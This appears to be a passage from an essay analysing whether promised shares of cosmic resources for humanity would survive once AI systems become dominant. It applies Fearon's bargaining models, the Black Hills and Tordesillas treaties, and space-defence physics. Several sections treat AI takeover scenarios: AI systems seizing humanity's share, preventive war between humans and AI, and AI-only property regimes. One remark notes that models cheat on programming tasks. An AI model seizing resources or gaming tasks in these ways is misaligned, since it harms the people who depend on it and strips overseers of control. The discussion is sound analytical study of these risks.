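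Survival is also much less than a guaranteed share. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's figures imagined an AI system that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. This system would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. But it would give humanity no stars beyond those needed for survival, because it would gain 990 more points by using each star itself. An AI with slight concern for humans might keep them alive on one planet, or in a digital archive, and take the rest of their galaxy. It might also care about the wrong thing, such as some pattern in human brains that it could reproduce with fewer resources and without any people.

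### AI systems that follow existing rules

AI systems might respect a human share because they had learned to obey human institutions, whether or not they cared about people. In *On owning galaxies* (January 2026), Simon Lermen argues that this is very unlikely because property rights last only while somebody has the power to enforce them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. A chief executive who had secretly made a superintelligence personally loyal would not step down because the board showed him a document proving it could dismiss him. An AI system that followed every contract exactly could still persuade people to sign away their property. Lermen does not expect a benevolent AI to protect present fortunes either, since it would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over.

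Scott Alexander replied that Lermen had left out an AI that is neither hostile nor a moral reformer. Developers already train models to follow a specification, a document describing how they should behave. Alexander expects future specifications to keep telling models to serve their users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, which might come to include government officials. A company would give a good remote worker roughly the same instructions. If the training worked, and superintelligence arrived before anyone had time to change the approach, money and law could continue afterward. A chief executive who wanted a personally loyal AI would have to write that into a public document or conspire with the staff who train and test the models.

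Other participants replied that models still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests they have not fully absorbed their specifications. They also argued that rules written for chatbots give little guidance to a system that could run a state, and that the few people who controlled the board might keep everything for themselves. Alexander accepted that no current training method generalises fully, and defended this outcome only as one of many possibilities.

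Even if Alexander's scenario came true, humanity would not automatically get a share. Obedient AI systems would uphold whatever rules were already in place. Today's rules give nobody title to a galaxy and reserve none for humanity, though they give investors a claim on the profits of AI companies. Governments would have to write humanity's share into law before they came to depend on AI systems to uphold it.

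### Offering property to AI systems

While people still control the computers, they could also make the offer themselves, promising AI systems property in return for cooperation. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that without such an arrangement, humans and AI systems with conflicting goals will be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 points if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 point instead of 3.

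Salib and Goldstein expect little from laws against mistreating AI systems. They would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small, mutually beneficial exchanges, all of which a war would end. In the example, if trade raised the value of peace from 3 points to 6, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to fight, so each would need good reason to believe the other wanted peace.

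One critic asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib answered with the example of an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and whose supply of chips is limited. Instead of using a chip to run a maintenance robot, it might keep the chip searching for primes and pay humans to maintain its servers, perhaps with a vaccine that takes it few resources to provide. The critic replied that AI systems could keep building chips and copying workers until none of them needed a human. Salib conceded that humanity might be doomed if covering the whole Earth in solar panels were by far the cheapest source of power. But even if AI systems came to own nearly all property, he argued, humans could be very rich by present standards, much as South Korea prospered through trade with the larger American economy. That outcome resembles the small fixed fraction, but it would arise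 through trade and guarantee no minimum.

Humans could also offer AI systems a share of the galaxies. An AI system with linear utility will settle for a share close to its odds of winning, so one with a 1 per cent chance of seizing everything should accept any credible promise of more than 1 per cent. If humans promised it 2 per cent, or 400 million galaxies, they would give up only about a thirtieth of one doubling. An AI system with a 99.99 per cent chance of success would leave humans at most 0.01 per cent, so the tiny human share in Shulman and Bostrom's example is about what people could expect if they bargained after losing nearly all their power.

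The best offer to an AI system depends on what it wants. Redwood Research suggests that impatient AI systems would be more willing to make deals with humans, because much of the value of a takeover might fade before they could complete it. Their impatience would also make them care little about a galaxy they couldn't reach for millions of years, so humans would do better to offer them computing time now.

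Each side would find it hard to check the other's good faith. People can inspect an AI system's finished work and confirm a security flaw it reports, but they cannot tell whether it has reported every flaw or will keep its word once it no longer needs them. The AI system would know even less. Developers test models in invented situations and control what they read, so an offer of property might be another test. Without legal rights, the AI could not sue over a false promise, and its developer might delete it before the payment was due. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This would preserve a model that was owed payment, but it would not oblige anyone to pay it.

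Human trustees could hold property for an AI system under existing law, though the AI would then depend on the trustees and the courts. The AI could more easily inspect software that released the payment automatically, but people can override software too. Peterson and colleagues describe the DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum network under the principle that the code was the law. In 2016 hackers used a flaw in the fund's code to take about $60 million, and the network's community responded by adopting a new version of Ethereum that reversed the theft. An AI system could therefore inspect all the code in such a contract and still not know whether people would reverse the result if they disliked it.

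## Why a promise can fail when power shifts

The Ethereum users who reversed the DAO theft set aside their own principle because nobody could stop them. Whichever party is strongest once growth has ended could likewise set aside an early allocation of the galaxies. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts by asking why rational states ever fight.

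War is puzzling because fighting is wasteful, so some peaceful split would leave both sides better off, even if they have linear utility. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all the money. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

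Fearon finds two convincing reasons why the parties might fail to reach a bargain they both prefer to conflict. Each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have a motive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which the bargain fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. He compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Even if they understand each other's motives perfectly, they may be unable to trust each other without a sheriff.

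### The largest share a stronger party will respect

Suppose growth has ended, the total is 1, and the weaker party holds a promised share $s$. The stronger party has $1-s$ if it keeps the peace. If it fights, it wins everything with probability $p$ and pays a cost $c$, so it can expect $p-c$. Assume that it values resources linearly and cares about nothing else. It then keeps its promise only if $1-s$ is at least $p-c$, which means that

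$$s \leq 1 - p + c$$

| Stronger party's chance of winning | Cost of fighting, as a share of the total | Largest share it will respect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% |
| 99% | 2% | 3% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 100% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

An agreement guaranteeing two evenly matched parties at least 10 per cent each would look very safe, because each would let the other keep up to 60 per cent rather than fight. If one of them later had a 99 per cent chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 2 per cent of the resources by fighting, it would let the other keep only up to 3 per cent. It would then break a 10 per cent guarantee but still keep a 1 per cent guarantee. The stronger party need not have lied when it signed, since keeping the promise may have been in its interest at the time.

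Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, points out that some holdings are too small to be worth conquering. Even if an attacker is certain to win, it may leave alone a holding worth less than $c$, its losses from fighting. Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 per cent for humanity, about 2 million galaxies, would be safe if an attacker would lose more by taking those galaxies than they are worth.

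The resources needed for a conquest probably depend on its size. If seizing each galaxy used up half a galaxy's worth of resources, an unbeatable party would gain from taking any number of them, so no share, however small, would be safe.

The formula also assumes that an attacker who loses forfeits everything it has. If distance protects its home territory, it risks only what it spends on the attack. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever $ps$ exceeds $c$, so the largest safe share is $c/p$. This lowers the limit from 60 per cent to 20 for evenly matched parties, and from 3 per cent to about 2 for an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of winning.

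### While the total is still growing

Now suppose that peace will multiply the total by $G$ and that a fight would forfeit all of this growth. The stronger party can expect $(1-s)G$ from peace and still only $p-c$ from fighting, so the limit becomes

$$s \leq 1 - \frac{p-c}{G}$$

For the party with a 99 per cent chance of winning at a cost of 2 per cent, the limit changes as follows:

| Growth still to come | $G$ | Largest share it will respect |
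|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10 | 90% |
| Twofold | 2 | 52% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 12% |
| 5% | 1.05 | 8% |
| None | 1 | 3% |

A 10 per cent guarantee is safe for as long as peace would still add about 8 per cent to the total. During that time, a party that would never break its word behaves exactly like one that would break it as soon as it stood to gain. Compliance during growth is therefore weak evidence of compliance afterwards. Observers who began with even odds on which kind of party they were dealing with should still have even odds after a million years of perfect compliance.

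A perfectly patient party would reach that point only when settlement was nearly complete, tens of billions of years from now. An impatient one could reach it very early. For example, a party might discount the future by 1 per cent a year in a civilisation that grows only by expanding its frontier at constant speed. After about 4,000 years, all future growth would be worth only about 8 per cent as much to that party as what was already settled, and the 10 per cent guarantee would begin to fail with almost every galaxy still unsettled.

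Growth gives no protection if the winner can resume it after the war. The winner of a quick war would then also get the larger total, so $G$ would multiply both sides of the comparison and the limit would be 3 per cent from the beginning. A long war that wrecked both economies might well forfeit the growth, but a superintelligence that seized power in a week might forfeit almost none of it. The 90 per cent figure therefore applies to slow and ruinous wars, which a much stronger party is least likely to have to fight.

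### The danger before the shift

A party that expects to become weaker can have a reason to fight early. Suppose two parties are evenly matched today and each would lose a tenth of the total by fighting, so each can expect 0.4 from a war. If one of them expects its rival to reach the 99 per cent position, the most it can rely on later is 0.03. Half each would be better for both than a war, and the rising party would gladly promise it. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know that the promise would be worthless once the rising party was dominant.

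In Fearon's analysis, the declining party fears the peace it will have to accept when it can no longer resist its rival's demands, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched Russia's army grow. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, without attacking either country. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a war, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, but the fear made them more willing to risk war.

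Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much a rising party can credibly offer. That party can hand over everything available now, but for the future it can promise no more than the total minus what it could then win by fighting. War follows when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, the rising party's expected gain from a war increases from 0.4 to 0.97, a shift of 0.57, while peace saves only 0.2 because each side would have spent 0.1 on fighting. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, no credible offer can prevent the war.

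Giving the declining party generous transfers before a sudden shift does not solve this problem. On the last day before the shift, that party can still choose between 0.4 and 0.03, no matter what it has already received and spent.

Peace is easier to maintain when power shifts gradually. Suppose the declining party discounts the future by 1 per cent a year and can expect 0.4 from a fight today. If that figure is falling by less than about 0.6 percentage points a year, extra income now can make up for the loss, so waiting another year is always worthwhile. If it is falling faster, even the entire income of both parties would not be enough. If the party does not discount the future at all, extra income cannot make up for even the slowest decline. Patience therefore makes war more likely here, although people usually expect it to help cooperation. This matters for dividing cosmic resources because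 anyone who plans for billions of years is extremely patient.

Advances in AI could shift power unusually fast. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence, and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one of them succeeds. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the same argument to a conflict between humans and AI systems. He expects AI abilities to jump as developers add data and computing power, or as systems improve themselves, so any bargain made today could soon be out of date. He considers only AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity, because far stronger ones would no more need to bargain with people than people need to bargain with ants. On this view, preventive war is most likely while either side could still win.

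Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States could reassure other governments that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. A government that feared this might risk even nuclear war to prevent it, although researchers disagree sharply about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest think that reassurance is very difficult if a rival is certain this will happen, and much easier if it doubts that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would want to use it that way.

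These doubts can keep the rival at peace. In the example above, suppose the rival will keep half of everything unless the worst happens, in which case it will keep 0.03. It does better to wait as long as it thinks the worst is less than about 21 per cent likely. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined probability is 18 per cent, so the rival stays at peace. But evidence that made any one of the three certain would raise the combined probability to at least 30 per cent, which is above the threshold.

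### Losing a share a slice at a time

A weaker party may also lose its share without a war. In his 1996 paper, Fearon models two states that bargain over territory that is a source of military strength. In each round, one state demands a new border, and the other accepts it or fights. If the second state accepts, it will be weaker when it faces the next demand.

Fearon proves that the second state won't fight, even though it can see where this is leading, provided that small changes in territory produce only small changes in the odds of victory. Each time, the demanding state asks for as much as it can without making it worthwhile for the other to fight, a method known as "salami tactics".

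In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Suppose a war would cost the second state as much as the whole territory yields in a year, and that it values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. The second state will then give up 1 per cent of the territory every year. If it starts with half, it will disappear in about 50 years without ever having had a good enough reason to fight.

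Whether the losses stop depends on how much a side's holdings affect its chance of winning. If a slightly larger holding makes a side much more likely to win, the larger side gradually absorbs the smaller. A 60–40 division could then start such a takeover, though only between parties close enough to fight each other. Sandberg's race between two groups, in which the one with more resources takes everything, is an extreme case. If extra territory adds little to a side's chances, the border settles at a rough balance almost regardless of where it began.

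War can again occur in the model when control of one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, suddenly changes the odds of winning. The owner may prefer fighting to giving it up, because it knows further demands will follow. Fearon's 1995 paper gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him to stop there, and their refusal led to the Winter War.

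Powell shows that if war destroys a fixed fraction of what the parties are fighting over, a sudden shift in power must be fairly large to make fighting certain. If war destroys a fifth, control of the territory must change the odds of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Few individual stars would change the odds that much, but the Sun might, so parties could go to war over the solar system even if they had agreed on how to divide every distant galaxy.

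### What the formula leaves out

The threshold applies to a single decision between two parties with only resources at stake. Real parties may have other reasons to keep a promise, and some of these can be added to the formula as an extra loss from breaking it. For example, if a war would end trade with the weaker party that was worth 5 per cent of the total to the stronger one, the limit after growth would rise from 3 to 8 per cent.

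Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because someone who cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow, but this only works if the victim survives. Fearon observes that the prospect of future meetings, however many, won't deter one of his gunslingers from firing a shot that kills the other. His later paper, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), adds that even when both sides will survive, a long future makes agreements harder to reach, though easier to enforce. Each side has more reason to hold out for better terms when it will have to live with them for longer. An agreement meant to last for billions of years would give everyone a very strong reason to hold out.

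Reputation gives the stronger party an incentive to keep a promise only while it still needs others' trust. Patell and Guest think this incentive would be small compared with what a state with an overwhelming advantage could gain by defecting, especially because voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when their own country benefited. Distance would weaken the incentive further, because most other parties might never hear of a breach in a remote galaxy.

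Allies could help a weak party more directly by making it harder to defeat. If they cut the stronger party's chance of winning from 99 to 80 per cent, the limit would rise from 3 to 22 per cent. But other powers can also join in taking what the weak party has, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did when they divided Poland among themselves in the eighteenth century.

A party might also keep its word because it values honesty. If it would give up a tenth of the universe rather than break a promise, it would respect a share of up to 13 per cent. This motive is the most important omission, because it is the only one that could protect a party too weak to offer trade or attract allies. But values can change, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. New people take office, existing leaders change their minds, and great power may itself make its holders more aggressive. A signatory's sincerity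 is therefore of limited use when the agreement must also bind the signatory's successors.

Aversion to risk raises the limit on the share a stronger party will respect, but it may not raise it enough to save a promise. In the earlier example, where the total is 1,000 and defeat leaves a party with 0.5, a party with logarithmic utility and a 99 per cent chance of winning would respect a share of about 9 per cent. That is three times the limit for a party with linear utility, but a 10 per cent guarantee would still fail. These figures all depend on what the stronger party believes about its chances, so an overconfident party may break a promise it would have been wiser to keep.

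### The Black Hills

The United States made a territorial promise of this kind to the Sioux, a group of peoples that includes the Lakota, and broke it within nine years. The Supreme Court recounted the history in a 1980 opinion, reproduced by Justia. The Fort Laramie Treaty of 29 April 1868 ended a war in which the Sioux, under Red Cloud, had fought to keep settlers off their land. It reserved about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". No later cession would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

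In the summer of 1874 an army expedition under George Armstrong Custer confirmed gold in the Black Hills. At first the army had orders to keep prospectors out. In 1875 a government commission offered the Sioux $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year in rent, but the Sioux would not sell for less than $70 million. That November, General Philip Sheridan reported that President Grant had secretly decided to stop resisting the miners. The government could break its promise without invading the reservation, by no longer protecting the land from its own citizens. A state that had promised a galaxy to someone else could likewise let its companies settle there.

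War followed in 1876. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn on 25 June, but those who later surrendered lost their weapons and horses and depended on government rations. In August Congress voted to stop funding the rations unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. A new commission presented an agreement it had already prepared, and only about 10 per cent of the adult men signed it. Congress enacted it anyway on 28 February 1877, taking more than 7 million acres.

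This fits the threshold quite well. The promise held while few settlers wanted the land and breaking the promise would have meant another costly war. The discovery of gold made breaking it more attractive even before the Sioux became much weaker. In Fearon's model, the cost of a war matters only relative to the value of the prize, so a $1 million campaign is expensive if the land is worth $2 million and cheap if it is worth $20 million. A similar discovery could endanger a share of the universe. If somebody found a way to use dark matter, the owner of a galaxy that nobody had wanted might suddenly need to defend it.

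The sequence also resembles salami tactics, because each loss left the Sioux less able to resist the next. An 1851 treaty had recognised Sioux territory covering all of today's South Dakota and parts of four neighbouring states. The 1868 treaty left them the smaller reservation and some hunting rights outside it. The 1877 act took the Black Hills and the hunting rights, and Congress later reduced the reservation further.

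Compensation took another century. The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special act in 1920, and the Court of Claims dismissed their case in 1942. A federal commission later put the land's 1877 value at $17.1 million, nearly three times the government's offer. In 1979 the Court of Claims awarded that sum with 5 per cent annual interest, and the Supreme Court upheld the award on 30 June 1980. Counsel Stack's *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979) gives the principal as $17,553,484, including $450,000, which earned no interest, for gold that trespassers had removed. With simple interest to the day of the ruling, the total was about $106 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought it to roughly $2.6 billion.

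The Sioux have refused the money because the Black Hills are sacred to them, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Sioux Nation*. In an introduction to Blackmun's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, Jace Weaver puts the unclaimed sum at more than $2 billion. Paying damages can deter a breach or make up for one only if the victim would accept money instead of what it lost. A community that had lived in a galaxy for a billion years might not accept another galaxy in exchange, though someone who wanted it only for its energy might.

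The comparison fails in several respects. The Sioux already lived on the land, whereas the parties to an early allocation would be dividing places nobody had reached. The Sioux also relied on their opponent for food, so Congress could coerce them in a way that would not work on a party with its own star. Finally, a single broken treaty cannot show how often such promises fail, especially when it is famous because it failed.

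The American economy was also still growing quickly in 1877, but this did not protect the treaty. Taking the Black Hills forfeited none of that growth and gave the country more land and gold to grow with. If growth protected promises in the way the formula suggests, the treaty should have been safe for decades.

The greatest difference is that the United States had courts that could eventually rule against its own government. No court has authority over the parties who might divide the galaxies. If one of them became as dominant as the United States was in 1877, the others could seek a remedy only through that party's own institutions and with its permission, which the Sioux waited 43 years to get.

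## What could make an early division hold

A stronger party that breaks its promise may lose more than the cost of the fighting. If $L$ stands for everything else it would lose, the largest share it will respect becomes

$$s \leq 1 - p + c + L$$

where $p$ is its chance of winning and $c$ is what a war would cost it. A support for the agreement has to lower $p$ or raise $c$ or $L$, and it has to keep doing so after one party has become far stronger than the others.

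### Owners who fear being next

One candidate for $L$ is the damage a theft does to everybody's property, including the thief's. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law To Values*, argues that people should care more about whether future robots and humans live under the same law than whether those robots share their values. He compares this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who will respect their property. If robots far more capable than people kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans, our "retirement income" could buy a comfortable place in a very rich universe.

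In a follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson explained why the strong might obey such a law. In his example, short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but then blond people might be the victims next week, and nobody knows where the killing would end. Organising the first attack is hard, and its success makes the next one easier to organise. A targeted group with friends and customers throughout society will also hear of the plan early and can suggest a different victim.

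In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive applies this reasoning to AI systems that own property. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it by constitutional amendment or by force, but some 340 million other Americans would gain only about $3,000 each, and even a slight fear of being next would outweigh that. Salib and Goldstein's (2026) argument depends on AI systems wanting to buy human labour, but Guive's could still work if human labour became worthless.

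By the same calculation, a small share of the galaxies is also much safer than a large one. Suppose 100 AI systems hold equal parts of everything except humanity's 0.01 per cent, and that any seizure destroys half of what is seized. If they robbed humanity, each would increase its holdings by 0.005 per cent. If that led to the robbery of one of the 100, chosen at random, each would lose 0.5 per cent on average. They should therefore expect to lose by robbing humanity if doing so raises the chance of one further robbery by more than 1 percentage point. If humanity held 10 per cent instead, each would gain 5.6 per cent, and it would take about 11 further robberies to cancel that out.

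The result depends on some resources being destroyed. If none were, an AI system with linear utility would be indifferent to the risk, because its 1 per cent chance of losing everything would balance its 99 per cent chance of sharing what was taken.

Guive's main example of waste is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and grain, and production collapsed because people had little reason to work or invest. Such losses are large in a growing economy. After growth has ended, there is little investment left to discourage, and stored energy remains usable even if its owner fears losing it. This part of $L$ therefore shrinks at about the time when the agreement most depends on it.

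### The line between humans and machines

The fear of being next also depends on nobody knowing where the robberies will stop. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being attacked. Breaking up that group is hard, because anyone who tries to recruit a majority for a robbery risks being reported to the rest. The group can hold even if many members are powerless, as long as power is spread among enough of the others. But a sharp division in society makes recruiting easier, since everyone can guess which side everyone else will take. It also makes the robbery look like a special case, so an AI system that helps rob humans has little reason to expect that AI systems will be next.

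Simon Lermen makes a similar objection to owning galaxies. Several AI systems might well respect one another's property, as countries observe international law because they lose less that way than by going to war, but humans would not be parties to their arrangement. Guive accepts that "property for AIs only" is one of three rules that AI systems could settle on instead of the present one. The others are property for a single dominant system and property for those with superhuman skill at coordinating. Guive thinks all three are unlikely if AI develops gradually and many kinds of AI system work inside mixed organisations. The case for gradual development rests partly on Guive's estimate, based on very noisy data, that AI research has only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of speeding itself up explosively.

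The seizure of the Black Hills supports Lermen's argument. When Congress took them from the Sioux in 1877, investors in New York did not conclude that their own deeds were worthless, because they understood that the Sioux were under a different rule. Guive replies that dispossession harmed the United States even then. After Andrew Jackson's government expelled the Cherokee in breach of its treaties, other tribes had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars that followed were costly. That is true, but the harm did not stop the expulsions.

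Hanson's comparison with retirees has a related weakness. Patel makes the same comparison in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, noting that Americans with six-figure incomes give about a fifth of their income to old people because tax evasion or emigration would be worse. But workers expect to grow old themselves, and most have parents, while no AI system will ever become a human pensioner. Retirees also vote, and a reader of Patel's essay could find hardly any group that had lost its economic power and kept its political power. If AI systems could vote, they could legally tax land or energy until people could no longer afford to hold any.

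Patel points out that people start with plenty of leverage because they own the computers, factories and capital. An AI-run company that leased factories from humans would outgrow one that tried to build its own civilisation in the desert. This gives AI systems a reason to enter the human property system, but only until they can build everything themselves.

A clause that reserves 0.01 per cent "for humans" is meant to guarantee humanity a share, but it also writes the dangerous line between humans and AI systems into the agreement. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* recommends blurring that line through one set of laws and as many mixtures of human and machine as possible. Giving individual people titles in funds that AI systems also owned would blur it better than a separate human reserve would. But even a shared fund would have a list of members, and AI systems could use it to find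 the humans.

Mutual recognition can survive a general shift of power from humans to AI systems if many of those systems still fear each other and see no safe point at which to stop once they start seizing others' shares. It does not survive the rise of one party stronger than all the others combined, because that party has no reason to fear that its own share will be seized next.

### Tordesillas

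Dividing territory before reaching it has a historical precedent. In 1493, after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Pope Alexander VI awarded Spain the lands beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal objected, and on 7 June 1494 the two kingdoms signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which moved the line to 370 leagues west of Cape Verde. Spain could claim lands west of the line, and Portugal could claim lands east of it. Six years later a Portuguese fleet landed in Brazil, on Portugal's side.

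The division kept Spain and Portugal from fighting a major war over their discoveries for a long time. Each got what it most wanted, with Portugal keeping the sea route round Africa to India and Spain keeping the islands Columbus had found. Neither could have taken the other's share without heavy losses. In the formula, $c$ was high relative to the value of what was at stake.

Spain and Portugal were much less successful at drawing the line. The treaty called for a joint expedition to fix the line's position, but the expedition never sailed, and nobody could measure longitude accurately at sea. Magellan's ships reached the Moluccas, the islands that produced cloves, in 1521. Both kingdoms claimed the islands because the treaty did not settle where the line ran on the far side of the world. Experts met in 1524 and failed to agree. In 1529 Spain, which needed money, sold its claim to Portugal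 for 350,000 ducats, although the islands were in fact on Portugal's side of the line.

Neither kingdom kept strictly to its half. Spain colonised the Philippines from 1565, although they lay on the Portuguese side, and settlers in Brazil pushed far west of the line. In 1750 the two crowns annulled the treaty and adopted borders based mostly on who occupied what. The agreement had formally lasted 256 years, partly because each side tolerated large breaches by the other.

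The division between Spain and Portugal also went through a shift in power. In 1580 Philip II of Spain used an army to enforce his claim to the Portuguese throne, and he and his successors ruled both kingdoms until 1640. Philip promised to leave Portugal's empire in the hands of Portuguese officials, and mostly did. But Portugal's colonies now belonged to the king of Spain, so Spain's enemies attacked them.

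Those enemies had never accepted the division. Francis I of France is supposed to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. French colonists settled in the bay of Rio de Janeiro in 1555. The Dutch seized Portuguese forts in the Moluccas from 1605 and held north-eastern Brazil from 1630 to 1654. These countries had no share under the treaty to lose by ignoring it, and Spain and Portugal were not strong enough to keep them out.

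An early allocation that only the United States and China signed would have the same weakness if others could one day build probes. People who already lived in the Americas were worse off than the French. European rulers recognised titles to land bought or captured from one another, while taking land from its inhabitants. Lermen expects AI systems to make the same arrangement with each other.

### Whether distance favours the defender

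Parties to an early division would not need to trust their neighbours if attacking always left the attacker worse off. This could happen under a defence advantage, where holding a star system takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Suppose an attacker risks only the forces it sends, and building them takes resources worth $k$ times as much as the galaxy they are meant to capture. With linear utility, it expects to gain from attacking only if its chance of winning is greater than $k$. If $k$ is above 1, even a certain victory is a net loss. This is true however many galaxies the weaker party owns, so large shares would be protected as well as small ones.

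The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the most detailed case that $k$ is high. Wiblin's *War in space* presents it through a hypothetical war between two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy's owners have harnessed all of its stars and have nothing left to invent. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

Lasers are the fastest weapon. If all the solar collectors in a galaxy fired together, they might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The victim would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam. But from 2.5 million light-years away, the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit stars and planets, whose motion is predictable, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that kept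 changing course at random.

A missile travelling close to light speed can look for its target and steer on the way, but the defender may see it coming. If the missile travels at a fraction $v$ of light speed and the defender first spots it at a distance of $d$ light years, the warning time is $d(1/v - 1)$ years.

| Distance at which the defender sees the missile | 90% of light speed | 99% | 99.99% |
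|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 1.1 years | 37 days | 9 hours |
| 10,000 light years | 1,100 years | 100 years | 1 year |
| 2.5 million light years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years | 250 years |

With enough warning, the defender can deflect the missile instead of destroying it. If a missile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed were given a sideways push of 1 metre per second when it was 1,000 light years away, it would miss by 35 million kilometres unless it could correct its course. Pushing it with lasers close to home takes far less energy than launching it.

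Invasion ships do worst, because they have to stop. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that they must carry fuel for braking and spend more energy accelerating that fuel. A ship whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of light speed needs about 240 tonnes of propellant to stop each tonne of cargo from half light speed, and about 2.5 million tonnes to stop it from 90 per cent. The exhaust also makes the ship's approach visible for thousands of years, and the defenders can draw on the industry of an entire galaxy.

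All of this comes from calculation, since nobody has fought such a war. Others expect the opposite. In *Colder War*, Gwern describes a war in which solar systems do not see incoming ships until it is too late. Going by the table, both views may be right at different scales. A galaxy can have millennia to respond, while a star under attack from its neighbour might have hours. Millidge's argument is therefore much stronger for owners of whole galaxies than for individuals who, under an equal distribution, might share one galaxy with hundreds of others.

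Defenders must also have prepared for an attack. Wiblin says they should take their stars apart for fuel and spread their people among billions of moving habitats, which would make an attack "like trying to punch holes in a fog". They would need sensors across the galaxy, hidden weapons for striking back, and a way to find any self-copying machine that slipped through. An owner who wanted to live around ordinary stars could not do all this and would remain an easy target. An attacker could not capture those stars with a laser, but it could threaten to destroy them unless the owner met its demands.

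A large shift in power could also reduce the defender's advantage. Wiblin describes a war between equals, and an advantage in that war might not hold against an owner of a thousand galaxies. In a simple model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, every unit on each side can fire at the enemy. An attacker ten times as numerous as the defender wins and loses units equal to only 5 per cent of the defender's original force. If each defending unit killed ten times as fast as an attacking one, the attacker would still win, but its losses would rise to 51 per cent of that force. Defenders would have to kill 100 times as fast to stop the attack, and even then they would lose to an attacker 100 times as numerous. The attacker would also use up resources carrying its forces between galaxies, which might be enough to keep $k$ above 1.

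### Possession is not title

Defence advantage protects whoever is already in a galaxy, whether or not it belongs to them. Wiblin concludes that whoever grabs a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a fairly short period of settlement would determine the long-term distribution of resources. Suppose an agreement gives a galaxy to you, but my probes arrive first. To take it back, you would face the same ruinous odds as any other attacker, so I could keep it permanently.

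Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* also treats this as a danger, because if nobody could attack a star system, any distribution of power would be stable, including one in which a few people had everything. An early allocation would therefore be safe once the assigned owners had moved in, but it would need some other protection until then.

Humans would be in a particularly weak position during that time. Wiblin emphasises that they live on one planet, whose orbit anybody can predict for billions of years. If they kept the solar system while AI systems settled everything around it, they would have none of the advantages of a dispersed and well-armed galaxy.

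### When galaxies drift out of range

The expansion of space will eventually reduce the attacker's chance of winning to zero. On today's map, the 16.5-billion-light-year limit on travel halves about every 12 billion years. An attack at a fraction $v$ of light speed on a target now $d$ billion light years away must therefore set out within roughly

$$t = 12 \log_2\left(\frac{16.5\,v}{d}\right) \text{ billion years}$$

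| Target as seen from the Milky Way | Distance today (light years) | Last launch at light speed | Last launch at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest large galaxies outside the Local Group | 12 million | 125 billion years from now | 85 billion years |
| The Virgo Cluster | 54 million | 100 billion years | 60 billion years |
| A galaxy much farther away | 1 billion | 50 billion years | 9 billion years |

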